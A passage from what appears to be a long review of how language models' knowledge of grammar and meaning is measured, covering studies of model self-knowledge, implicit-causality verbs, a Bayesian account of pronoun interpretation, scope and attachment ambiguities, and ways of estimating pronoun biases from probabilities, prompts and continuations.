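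The advantage also doesn't hold for every task. When Llama learned to predict whether it would give in to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", it was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) report another kind of self-knowledge in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and the models could then describe the behaviour, for example "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of people who write it. A model could then learn the description by association, without any access to its own behaviour.

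The positive and negative results are compatible. Fine-tuning can connect a model's answers to some of its own behaviour, but Song and colleagues tested ordinary models without such training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, cites Binder's experiments as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. An evaluator who asks an ordinary chat model about grammar can't assume that its answers are connected to its behaviour in this way.

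### Results from 2026

The strongest challenge to the null result is *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which found that, without fine-tuning, models did better on average at tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and working out which of five similar questions had produced a given response. But the study compared each model only with the others in its collection, with no near-twins and no correction for similarity, so the British and American models in the example above could have produced the same result.

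Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used stricter controls and reached a negative conclusion. They asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28. In a comparison across models, each model's predictions about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

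These results raise the same doubts about recent models, but they bear only indirectly on grammar. How often a model gives in to users is a pattern across many conversations, whereas its preference between two sentences comes from a handful of next-token distributions. A model may more easily report something it can compute while reading a single prompt.

Later attempts to train self-knowledge have had mixed success. Blandfort and Pawar followed Binder's approach with four models and found that training improved predictions of the behaviour it covered. But the training also changed that behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve predictions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. The improvement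 carried over to some new tasks, but models didn't consistently become better at predicting themselves than at predicting other models. Better predictions can come from learning how language models behave in general.

### Do prompts test comprehension?

If answers don't report probabilities, they may instead express facts about grammar that a model has picked up but can't necessarily apply. Pasternak, who tested models on stress, considers this explanation but also suggests another, that a model may use different knowledge to interpret text than to generate it. Prompts would then test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production, and neither would be the single correct measure of what the model knows about language.

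The way models process text makes this plausible. A word's probability depends only on what comes before it, but an answer comes after the whole sentence and can draw on everything the model computed while processing it. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the last word is unexpected, which lowers the sentence's probability. A reader who reaches the end can still work out that the sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". A model could likewise assign the last word a low probability and then judge the sentence acceptable. However, Pasternak's experiments compared accuracy, so they don't show that this is why the methods differ.

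Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, looked for such a division using probabilities alone. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals and combinations of animals. They then recalculated each token's probability after a reworded request for a poem and after a request to rate or comment on one, but never collected the model's opinion of the poem. In the full experiment, with four writing prompts and three rating prompts, switching from writing to rating changed a token's probability by about 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 2.0 points for rewording the request.

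The ratio between the two shifts was 1.8 for this model and between 1.5 and 2.1 for the four others tested, which included tuned models. The effect is consistent but small. The probabilities under writing and rating prompts still correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 in Llama.

The result also has a simpler explanation than separate modes of production and perception. A poem submitted for comment is a different kind of text from a poem an assistant writes on request, so a good predictor should give the words slightly different probabilities in each case. The experiment shows that evaluators should keep the context fixed when comparing probabilities, but we can't use it to determine whether a model's answers depend on comprehension, because it includes no answers.

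### What evidence would decide?

A direct way to find out whether a model's answers and preferences have a common source is to look for one inside the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using preferences they had trained into Qwen3-32B. They taught the model to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise or price, but never trained it to describe these preferences.

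The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices already fitted the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82. But when asked how much each feature mattered, it gave weights that correlated at only 0.25 with the ones its choices implied. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter, and estimated which parts of a small trained add-on mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38 of the network. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. The overall similarity between the parts used for the two tasks was 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones.

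The same approach could test answers about grammar. Researchers could find the parts of a model that make it write "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", alter them, and see whether its answers about the sentence change too. If the answers stay the same, they don't depend on the model's preference for "are" when it writes. They might depend instead on the information about grammaticality that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* found in hidden states, which is partly independent of string probability. The answers would then still be evidence of something the model has learned about grammar, even though they don't reflect its probabilities.

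Testing Pasternak's reading requires a different experiment that measures comprehension without asking for a judgement. For example, researchers could have a model continue a story after "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and check whether the continuation treats swimming as the only thing Lucy did. If the model's answers about such sentences match how it uses them in a story better than they match its probability of writing them, that would support Pasternak's reading. If they match neither, the comparison with knowing a recipe seems more apt.

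## Why can one probability not separate two readings of a pronoun?

Every direct measurement described so far compares two strings, such as a sentence with "are" and the same sentence with "is". But some judgements involve only one string. In "John infuriated Bill. He …", the pronoun can refer to John or to Bill, and the words are the same either way. A model therefore assigns "He" a single probability, which covers both readings.

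People tend to take "He" as John after "infuriated", but as Bill in "John praised Bill. He …". Knowing what this preference consists of helps explain why the model's probability can't reveal a similar one.

### Verbs that suggest a cause

If John infuriated Bill, we expect John to have done something infuriating, but if John praised Bill, we expect Bill to have earned it. Psycholinguists use the term "implicit causality" for a verb's tendency to make one participant seem to be the cause. Verbs like "infuriate" and "amaze" are subject-biased, and verbs like "praise" and "detest" are object-biased.

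These verbs also make people want an explanation. *Pronominal Reference and Pragmatic Enrichment* (Kehler and Rohde, 2015) reports that when people continued a story after such a verb, about 60% of the continuations gave a cause or reason, compared with 24% after sentences like "John saw Mary". An explanation is usually about whoever caused the event. In one set of data on subject-biased verbs, people mentioned the subject next in 84% of continuations that explained the event, but in 10% of those that described its result.

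Researchers measure two biases with this task. The next-mention bias is how likely people are to mention each character next, which researchers measure by showing only "John infuriated Bill." and noting whom people mention first. The interpretation bias is how likely people are to take the pronoun as referring to each character. To measure it, researchers add "He" and work out from the continuation who "He" must be.

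People consistently favour the subject more when they are given a pronoun than when they choose whom to mention. In a 2014 experiment by Hannah Rohde and Andrew Kehler, whose figures Lam and colleagues use as their human benchmark, adding the pronoun raised the share of continuations about the subject by 16.8 percentage points after subject-biased verbs and by 35.2 points after object-biased ones. Switching from an object-biased to a subject-biased verb raised the subject's share by 47.2 points without a pronoun, but by only 28.8 points with one. Other researchers have found the same extra preference for the subject in Mandarin, German and Catalan.

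### Bayes' rule for pronouns

In 1994 Rosemary Stevenson and colleagues found that people mostly use a pronoun when they mention the previous subject again, and a name when they mention someone else. Yet after "Amanda detested Brittany. She …", people mostly take "She" to be Brittany, the object. These findings at first seem contradictory, because if speakers keep pronouns for subjects, we would expect listeners to choose the subject.

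Kehler and several colleagues proposed an answer in 2008, using Bayes' rule:

P(character | pronoun) = P(pronoun | character) × P(character) / Σ P(pronoun | c) × P(c)

The sum runs over every character c that the pronoun could refer to. P(character) is the next-mention bias. P(pronoun | character) is the probability that a speaker who mentions that character uses a pronoun instead of, say, a name. We can call it the pronoun rate. (Kehler and Rohde call it the production bias, while Lam and colleagues use "production" for the task that measures next mention.)

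Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Amanda detested Brittany" people mention Amanda next with probability 0.2 and Brittany with probability 0.8, and that they use a pronoun with probability 0.8 when they mention Amanda and 0.4 when they mention Brittany. The products are 0.16 and 0.32, so "She" refers to Amanda with probability 0.16/0.48 = 0.33. The pronoun raises Amanda's probability from 0.2 to 0.33, but Brittany is still the better guess. Listeners can therefore choose the object even when speakers use pronouns more often for subjects.

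In its weak form, the account is only that the three quantities fit Bayes' rule. The strong form adds that meaning, including the choice of verb, affects whom people mention but not whether they use a pronoun, and that pronoun use depends instead on grammatical position or on what the sentence is about.

### Testing the account

Kehler and Rohde tested both forms with a small change of wording. Forty people continued stories that began with sentences such as "The boss fired the employee who was embezzling money" or "The boss fired the employee who was hired in 2002". The embezzling already explains the firing, so after the first sentence people should feel less need to give a reason and so mention the employee less often.

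Participants wrote fewer explanations after the embezzling sentences and mentioned the employee less often. When the story continued with "He", they took "He" to mean the employee less often. But the wording didn't change how much more often they used pronouns for the boss than for the employee (p = 0.92). Grammatical position alone can't explain the shift in interpretation, because the boss is the subject and the employee is the object in both sentences.

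Zhan, Levy and Kehler (2020) ran a larger test in *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference*. Their three experiments, with 50, 71 and 87 native speakers, used 16 subject-biased and 20 object-biased verbs, always with two characters of the same gender. In the first experiment, people mentioned the subject next in 77.7% of continuations after subject-biased verbs and 11.7% after object-biased ones. Adding a pronoun increased mentions of the subject, as Bayes' rule predicts, because people were more likely to use a pronoun when they mentioned the subject than when they mentioned the object.

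They then used the continuations written without a pronoun prompt to predict how people would interpret the pronoun prompt for each item. They compared this Bayesian prediction with two simpler ones. The Expectancy model uses only the next-mention bias, and the Mirror model uses only the pronoun rates. The table shows R², which measures how well the predictions follow differences between items, and the mean squared error, which also penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall.

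| | Bayesian | Expectancy | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: R² | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.278 |
| Experiment 1: error | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Experiment 2: R² | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.043 |
| Experiment 2: error | 0.043 | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Experiment 3: R² | 0.456 | 0.451 | 0.186 |
| Experiment 3: error | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.032 |

The Expectancy model tracks the differences between items well, but it predicts too few subject interpretations, so its error was the largest in every experiment. The Mirror model misses most of the differences between items. Only the Bayesian model does reasonably well on both measures, though it is not the best on each. Its error was not significantly smaller than the Mirror model's in the first two experiments, and in the third it was slightly larger (p = 0.051). Zhan and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prediction loses accuracy because it multiplies two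 noisy estimates, while each of the other models uses only one.

These experiments all used short invented sentences about two people. *Comparing models of pronoun production and interpretation via observational and experimental evidence* (Liao, Boleda and colleagues, 2024) used passages from existing texts and also found support for the Bayesian account. *A Bayesian Approach to German Personal and Demonstrative Pronouns* (Patterson, Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) extended the account to German. The strong form of the account is more controversial. Liao and colleagues found no effect of meaning on pronoun rates, and they cite fourteen other studies that found none and seven that did find one.

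A language model's next-mention bias and its interpretation bias are different quantities, so an evaluator can't tell how a model interprets a pronoun just from whom it tends to mention next.

### What the probability of "he" leaves out

The probability that a model gives to "He" after "John infuriated Bill." can be written as a sum over the two characters, if we ignore the small chance that "He" is somebody else:

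P(he | context) = P(John) × P(he | John) + P(Bill) × P(he | Bill)

The probabilities on the right also depend on the context. This sum is the bottom line of Bayes' rule. The interpretation bias is one of its two terms divided by the total:

P(John | he) = P(John) × P(he | John) / P(he | context)

Direct measurement gives us the total but not the terms. The table shows three invented cases with the same total.

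| Probability of mentioning John, Bill | Pronoun rate for John, Bill | P(he) | Probability that "He" is John |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68 | 0.47 |

An evaluator who reads 0.68 can't tell whether the model strongly favours John, strongly favours Bill or hardly favours either. The middle row is unlike human behaviour because the object has the higher pronoun rate, but the problem remains in the bottom row, where the subject has the higher rate.

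The evaluator could compare P(he) after "infuriated" with P(he) after "praised" if the pronoun rates were the same after both verbs, as the strong form of the Bayesian account holds for people. With rates of 0.8 for John and 0.4 for Bill, P(he) is 0.68 when John's chance of being mentioned is 0.7, and 0.52 when it is 0.3, so a drop in P(he) would indicate a shift towards Bill. But P(he) also falls to 0.52 if John's chance of being mentioned stays at 0.7 and the pronoun rates change to 0.7 for John and 0.1 for Bill, and then the probability that "He" is John rises to 0.49/0.52 = 0.94. Constant pronoun rates are not a safe assumption even for people, since Zhan and colleagues found higher rates after object-biased verbs in two of their three experiments.

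The terms of the sum have a meaning for a language model even though, as Lam and colleagues point out, models produce words from the context without first choosing whom to mention. We can define the terms by what the model goes on to write. Of all the texts that could follow "John infuriated Bill.", some begin with "He" and turn out to be about John, and others begin with "He" and turn out to be about Bill. The total probability of each group is one of the two terms. Apart from texts that never make clear who "He" is, the sum is then true by definition, however the model works inside.

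Lam and colleagues observe that both readings share the term P(he | context) and infer that a metalinguistic prompt is necessary. They are right about the shared term, but it is the probability of only one word, and the text after that word can still depend on the reading.

### Two readings, one string

Direct measurement compares the probabilities of strings, so it can't by itself separate two readings of the same string in the same context. The same problem arises with ambiguities that don't involve pronouns. In Hu and colleagues' formula, a string's probability is a sum over the messages it could convey, which doesn't show how much each message contributed.

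To learn about the readings, an evaluator has to add something that distinguishes them. This can be a story before the ambiguous sentence that fits one reading, or a continuation or question after it. Studies of two other ambiguities have tried each of these methods.

### A story before the sentence

"Every child climbed a tree" can mean that the children each climbed a tree, possibly different ones, or that they all climbed the same tree. Linguists describe this as a difference in the scope of the quantifiers "every" and "a". The first reading, which follows the order of the words, has surface scope, and the second has inverse scope. "A child climbed every tree" is ambiguous in the same way. With surface scope, a single child climbed all the trees, and with inverse scope, different children may have climbed different trees.

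Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, wrote two stories for each sentence, one for each reading, and measured the sentence's surprisal after each story. They counted the reading whose story gave the lower surprisal as the preferred one. They tested seven small or old models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on 30 English sentences of each order and their Chinese translations.

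For English sentences with "every" first, all seven models had lower surprisal after the surface-scope story, six of them significantly, which matches the human preference. For sentences with "a" first, the four models with a significant difference all preferred inverse scope. People, however, favour surface scope in both kinds of sentence, and in English more strongly when "a" comes first. Fang and colleagues call the models' result unexpected.

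A simpler explanation fits both results. "Every child climbed a tree" with surface scope and "A child climbed every tree" with inverse scope can both describe a scene in which different children climb different trees. Both sentences may just be more probable after a story about such a scene. If so, we learn little about scope from the results.

The stories also don't fully separate the two readings. If all the children climbed the same oak, then each of them climbed a tree, so "Every child climbed a tree" is true on both readings. A high probability after that story doesn't show that the model has the inverse reading.

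Even with perfect stories, this method would measure the probability of the sentence given a situation, like P(he | John), whereas an interpretation bias is the probability of a situation given the sentence, like P(John | he). To calculate the second from the first, we also need to know how probable each situation is. Suppose the sentence is twice as probable after the story with different trees, but stories with one shared tree are three times as common. The odds of different trees against a shared tree are then 2 × 1 to 1 × 3, so someone who read the sentence alone should favour the shared tree, with a probability of 0.6. Fang and colleagues modelled their test on an experiment in which people read a story and rated how acceptable the sentence was in it. The method suits that comparison, but it doesn't show how a model would interpret the sentence alone.

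### A question or a continuation after it

In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", the beard can belong to the man or to the son. Linguists call it low attachment when the relative clause "who had a beard" describes the nearer noun, "man", and high attachment when it describes "son". The sentence has only one probability, which cannot separate the two readings.

Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models directly in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*. They built sets of ambiguous sentences in six languages. Each prompt gave the sentence, a question such as "Who bought a dress?" and two numbered answers to choose from. In English, 65 people chose high attachment 26.8% of the time. Averaged over different orders of the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15.4% of the time, GPT-4o 19.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 15.7%.

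The order of the answers affected the results. In English, Claude chose high attachment 8.4% of the time when the answers came in the same order as in the sentence, and 23.2% when they were reversed. For Llama in Korean, reversing the order raised the figure from 22.9% to 55.2%, enough to change which reading it chose more often, although Lee and colleagues describe the models as generally consistent across orders.

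The question's wording may also matter. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to identify the relative clause and then the person it modifies. With this prompt, GPT-4o chose high attachment in only 0.8% of English sentences. The sentences were also different, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.8% and 19.7% to the prompt.

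The first of these studies also included sentences in which common knowledge favours one reading, such as "the son of the woman who had a beard" and "the daughter of the man who had a beard". People chose high attachment 11.5% of the time when the sentence favoured the nearer noun and 64.1% of the time when it favoured the farther one, a rise of 53 percentage points. The rise was 53 points for Llama, 72 for GPT-4o and 73 for Claude. When asked, these models therefore responded to plausibility at least as much as people did.

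*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used probabilities and found much less. It tested Turkish, in which the relative clause comes before both nouns. One of the 40 sentences means "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either the bodyguard or the model could have run away, but the model is more likely to have done so. Plausibility favoured high attachment in half of the sentences and low attachment in the other half.

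Karakaş gave each language model the ambiguous sentence followed by one of two short continuations that each fit only one reading. The reading whose continuation had the higher mean log probability per token counted as the model's preference.

Karakaş analysed answers from 86 Turkish speakers to a question about who did what, and their choices shifted strongly towards the more plausible reading. Plausibility had a weak, unstable or reversed effect on the models' preferences. But a continuation can also be more probable for reasons unrelated to the reading, such as containing a more common noun. Karakaş avoided systematic differences in word frequency between the two halves of the materials, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

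The two studies differ in language, sentences and models, so they can't show that models use plausibility when asked but not when they predict text. Two of the three models in the Turkish study were small, and the third used only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same models and sentences.

### When the answers are "he" and "she"

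Pronouns cause no such difficulty when each character has a different one. After "John infuriated Mary.", "He" can only be John and "She" can only be Mary, if nobody else is in the story. Each probability now contains a single term:

P(he | context) = P(John) × P(he | John)

P(she | context) = P(Mary) × P(she | Mary)

If Mary replaces Bill in the first row of the table of invented cases, "He" has a probability of 0.56 and "She" has 0.12. The evaluator can read off both and calculate that a pronoun here will refer to John with probability 0.56/0.68 = 0.82. This equals the interpretation bias in that row, because changing one character's gender splits the original total into its two terms.

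The match is exact only because the example keeps all the other numbers the same, and with a real model they may change. A writer has less reason to repeat a name when the pronoun is unambiguous, so the pronoun rates may rise, perhaps more for one character than for the other. The model may also write "he" more often than "she" whatever the verb. An evaluator can reduce this bias by also testing "Mary infuriated John" and averaging the preference for the subject over the two versions. The result still covers only sentences about a man and a woman, and the model may treat sentences about two men differently.

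## Can a pronoun bias be measured without asking the model?

Lam and colleagues infer that metalinguistic prompting is "necessary to elicit meaningful results" when a pronoun is ambiguous, because "He" has the same probability under either reading. But researchers had been measuring pronoun biases in language models since 2020, mostly without asking the models anything. They changed the characters, the pronoun or the text after it so that each reading had its own string. Such a change can also alter what the test measures, sometimes enough to reverse the result.

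The first invented case from the previous section can be used to compare these methods. After "John infuriated Bill.", the model mentions John next with probability 0.7 and Bill with probability 0.3, and its pronoun rates are 0.8 for John and 0.4 for Bill. A good method should recover the model's interpretation bias, the probability that "He" is John, which is 0.82.

### A man and a woman

In the most common design, one character is a man and the other a woman. Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, gave the early models GPT-2 and Transformer-XL sentences such as "John aggravated Mary." They then divided the probability of the subject's pronoun by the total probability of both pronouns, which for this sentence is P(he) / (P(he) + P(she)).

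They call this share the model's next-mention bias, but it is closer to the interpretation bias. As the previous section showed, the share equals the interpretation bias if replacing Bill with Mary changes neither whom the model mentions nor how often it uses a pronoun. In the invented example, the share is then 0.82 and the next-mention bias is 0.70.

The share equals the next-mention bias only if both characters have the same pronoun rate, and after "because" they nearly do. *John praised Mary because he?* (Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard, 2021) cites an experiment in which people who completed sentences like "John praised Mary because" began with "he" or "she" 94.2% of the time. With invented pronoun rates of 0.96 for John and 0.92 for Mary, the share is 0.71, almost the same as the next-mention bias. So we can learn little from a test with "because" about the extra preference for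 the subject that people show when a pronoun follows a full stop.

Most studies of this kind have nevertheless used "because", and the models' biases looked more human with it. Upadhye and colleagues found that after a full stop, GPT-2 gave the subject a 59% share with subject-biased verbs and 66% with object-biased ones, the reverse of the human pattern. After "because", the shares were 63% and 42%.

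Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, measured the surprisal of pronouns after "because" in 6,888 sentences with 246 verbs. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, subject-biased verbs made pronouns for the subject less surprising, and object-biased verbs made pronouns for the object less surprising, regardless of which character was the woman. In Transformer-XL, the verb affected only pronouns for the subject, and 25 networks of an older design showed no real effect.

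Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared models with people verb by verb, using 305 verbs. For GPT and a medium-sized GPT-2, the correlation with people's biases was 0.22. Models that fill gaps in a text, such as BERT, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.72. However, these models completed a different sentence, "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax", in which a made-up noun keeps the ending neutral.

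### Does changing a gender change the bias?

With a real model, the numbers for Mary may differ from those for Bill. For example, the pronoun rates may rise because "he" is no longer ambiguous. If both rise to 0.9, the share in the invented case falls to 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. An evaluator would then record a bias of 0.70 for a model whose interpretation bias with two men is 0.82.

A model may also be biased towards one gender. Davis and van Schijndel found that GPT-2 XL favoured "she" and their other models favoured "he". Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) used the same materials in *Implicit causality in GPT-2* and found that GPT-2 mostly followed the verb's bias, but was at chance for subject-biased verbs with a female subject.

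Testing each verb in both gender orders helps, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines the two. Suppose the invented model doubles the odds of "he" in every sentence. Without this preference, the odds of the subject's pronoun are 0.56/0.12 = 4.67. With it, they are 9.33 when John is the subject and 2.33 when Mary is. Averaging the logarithms of these odds and converting back gives 4.67 again, or a share of 0.82 for the subject's pronoun. Averaging the two shares, 0.90 and 0.70, gives 0.80 instead.

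Counting which pronoun is more probable loses much more information. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested each verb with 200 combinations of names and counted how often the subject's pronoun was more probable than the object's. Their score runs from −100, if the object's pronoun is always more probable, to 100, if the subject's always is. The model above would score 100. If it multiplied the odds of "he" by five instead of two, "he" would be more probable in both orders, and the score would be 0, as if the verb had no bias.

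They adjusted for such effects by subtracting each pronoun's average probability across prompts whose subject had the same gender. This raised the correlation with people from 0.22 to 0.38 for GPT-2 but only to 0.23 for GPT.

Even the kind of name can matter more than the verb. Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022), in *This isn't the bias you're looking for*, tested a German version of BERT on verbs like "annoy", followed by "because". With first names, the model gave the subject's pronoun the higher probability in 20% of prompts with a male subject and 8% with a female subject. With surnames, as in "Herr Müller", it did so in 56% and 82%. People wrote about the subject in more than 86% of their continuations, so a test using only surnames would have made the model seem fairly close to people. Part of the difference may come from German "sie", which means both "she" and "they".

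People sometimes show a gender bias too. Zarrieß and colleagues report that most human studies found no effect of gender, but that the continuations in one large study by Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues leaned towards male characters. The men in that study were also more likely to treat the male character as the cause. Davis and van Schijndel took their human scores from this study, as did Kementchedjhieva and colleagues.

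Finally, the share ignores every word except the two pronouns. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tests ten instruction-tuned models on a different pronoun task and also compares only the pronouns, because words like "the" can be more probable. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give the same share as 0.006 and 0.002, but in the second case the model will almost never begin with either pronoun. An evaluator should report the pronouns' total probability as well as the share.

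### Hidden states for two men

Davis and van Schijndel also studied sentences in which both characters had the same gender, such as "The mother amused the girl because she". They could not compare pronouns in these sentences, so they calculated how similar the model's hidden state at "she" was to those at "mother" and "girl" in each layer. If the model links the pronoun to the likely cause, "she" should be more similar to "mother" after "amused" and to "girl" after "applauded".

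The effects were small and one-sided. In GPT-2 XL, subject-biased verbs made the pronoun more similar to the subject from layer 15 to layer 47, but similarity to the object did not depend on the verb. In Transformer-XL, object-biased verbs made the pronoun more similar to the object in some layers, but subject-biased verbs had no significant effect. Its surprisals had shown the opposite pattern in sentences about a man and a woman.

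Davis and van Schijndel conclude that the models could use a verb's bias fully only when gender distinguished the characters. But they measured surprisal in the mixed-gender sentences and similarity in the same-gender ones, so the difference could come from the measures. Also measuring similarity in the mixed-gender sentences would have separated the two explanations. Similarity can be measured for an ambiguous pronoun without asking the model, but it is not a probability, and nobody knows what similarity would correspond to an interpretation bias of 0.82.

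### A name in place of the pronoun

Another way to separate the readings is to replace the pronoun with each name. Trinh and Le (2018) did this in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, using the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Trinh and Le replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and compared the probabilities of the two resulting sentences.

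The probability of a whole sentence includes the probability of the inserted words, so a model might choose the suitcase merely because "trophy" is rarer. Trinh and Le found that this caused many of the mistakes, so they also tried a partial score, the probability of only the words after the replacement ("is too big"). The partial score corrected 64 of the 102 mistakes that one model made with whole sentences. It must also have introduced new mistakes, since their best combination of 14 models solved only 63.7% of the 273 puzzles, where guessing would solve half. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that systems fine-tuned on such puzzles had passed 90% by 2019.

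The whole-sentence score has a worse flaw when the aim is to measure a bias after "John infuriated Bill." A writer who uses a name has chosen not to use a pronoun. If the model always uses one or the other, the probability of a name is the probability of mentioning that character times one minus the pronoun rate:

P("John" | context) = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.14

P("Bill" | context) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18

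Bill's name is more probable than John's, which has a share of only 0.44, even though "He" refers to John with probability 0.82. The method reverses the result because this model uses a pronoun for John so often that it seldom uses his name.

The partial score avoids this problem, but it requires words after the pronoun, and "John infuriated Bill. He …" has none. If the evaluator adds an ending, the partial score measures how well the ending fits each character and leaves out how likely each was to be mentioned. That suits a Winograd puzzle, where the ending usually determines the answer, but the implicit causality bias is a preference people have before they read the ending.

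### Endings that fit only one reading

An evaluator can instead keep the pronoun and compare two endings that each fit one character, as Karakaş did with relative clauses in Turkish. After "John infuriated Bill. He", the endings might be "apologised at once", which fits John, and "demanded an apology", which fits Bill. The probability of an ending that fits only John is

P(ending | he) = P(John | he) × P(ending | John, he)

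The first factor is the interpretation bias. The second is how predictable this ending is if "He" is John. Suppose John's ending has a probability of 0.001 on the John reading, and Bill's ending has a probability of 0.010 on the Bill reading. The products are 0.82 × 0.001 = 0.00082 for John's ending and 0.18 × 0.010 = 0.0018 for Bill's. Bill's ending is about twice as probable, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model favours Bill, although the interpretation bias favours John. Using many pairs of endings solves the problem only if the endings for one character are not generally more predictable than those for the other.

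The two endings can differ only in a name. "He" can't be Bill in "He was thinking about Bill", or John in "He was thinking about John", so an evaluator could compare the probabilities of the two names after "He was thinking about". Swapping the names in the first sentence and averaging would remove the effect of a preference for one name, but not the effect of a tendency to repeat the more recent name, which would look like a preference for the subject reading. The words "was thinking about" may also suit one character better than the other.

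In a 2013 experiment, people read "John praised Tim because he was a dax" and answered the question "Who do you think is a dax?" Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tried replacing the question with another ending that produces a name, "The one who was a dax was", and had the model complete it. They abandoned the idea because the models were mostly at chance on sentences whose verbs had no bias, and they suspected that the wording was too unnatural or required too much inference. These were small models from 2021 or earlier. The method would be worth trying again with current models because it works when both characters are men.

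An informative ending also doesn't remove the verb's influence. In another experiment, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used sentences such as "John praised Mary because ___ had done well", where the ending makes clear who is meant. All their models chose the right pronoun more often than chance, but the gap-filling models, which had the stronger verb biases, made more mistakes when the ending pointed to the character the verb did not favour.

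### Letting the model write on

The evaluator can also let the model continue the text freely and note whom it writes about, as psycholinguists do with people. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, had ChatGPT and the open chat model Vicuna complete sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because" and "Gary feared Anna because", 1,000 times each. ChatGPT continued with a pronoun for the object 95% of the time after verbs like "feared" and never after verbs like "scared". Vicuna did so 89% and 1% of the time, respectively.

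These biases are far stronger than those of the GPT-2 models, but ChatGPT and Vicuna were larger and also instruction-tuned, so either difference could explain the stronger biases. Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, separated the two by testing four models in both base and tuned versions. They worked in German, with 19 verbs like "fascinate" and 19 like "admire". Each sentence named a man and a woman and ended in "because" or "and so". With 40 pairs of names in both orders, this gave 6,080 continuations per model. A program identified the subject of each continuation, and its coding agreed well with human coding (a kappa of 0.85).

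When people continue the sentence "Mary fascinated Peter", they usually write about Mary after "because" and about Peter after "and so". With "admired", the pattern is reversed. Across verbs, the share of continuations about the subject after "because" therefore has a strong negative correlation with the share after "and so" (−0.94 in people). The table shows this correlation for the models.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
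|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Size and tuning both seem to matter. The smallest model showed no clear pattern even after tuning, while the largest already showed one as a base model. However, the base models received only the sentence, while the tuned ones also received an instruction to continue it, so some of the difference between the columns may come from that instruction and the chat format.

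The correlation also doesn't show how strong the biases are. The tuned Mistral's correlation is nearly human, but after "and so" it wrote about the subject in 96.2% of continuations with verbs like "admire", compared with 77.7% for people.

Kankowski and colleagues also replaced the connective with a comma, which left the type of continuation open. People wrote an explanation about 81% of the time, the base models only 15% to 17% of the time, and the tuned Mistral 93% of the time. If a model seldom explains the event, its continuations give little evidence of a bias about who caused it. This may be why GPT-2's biases looked more human after "because" than after a full stop. An evaluator can tell whether a model explained the event by reading its continuations, but not from the probabilities of "he" and "she".

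### From next mention to the ambiguous pronoun

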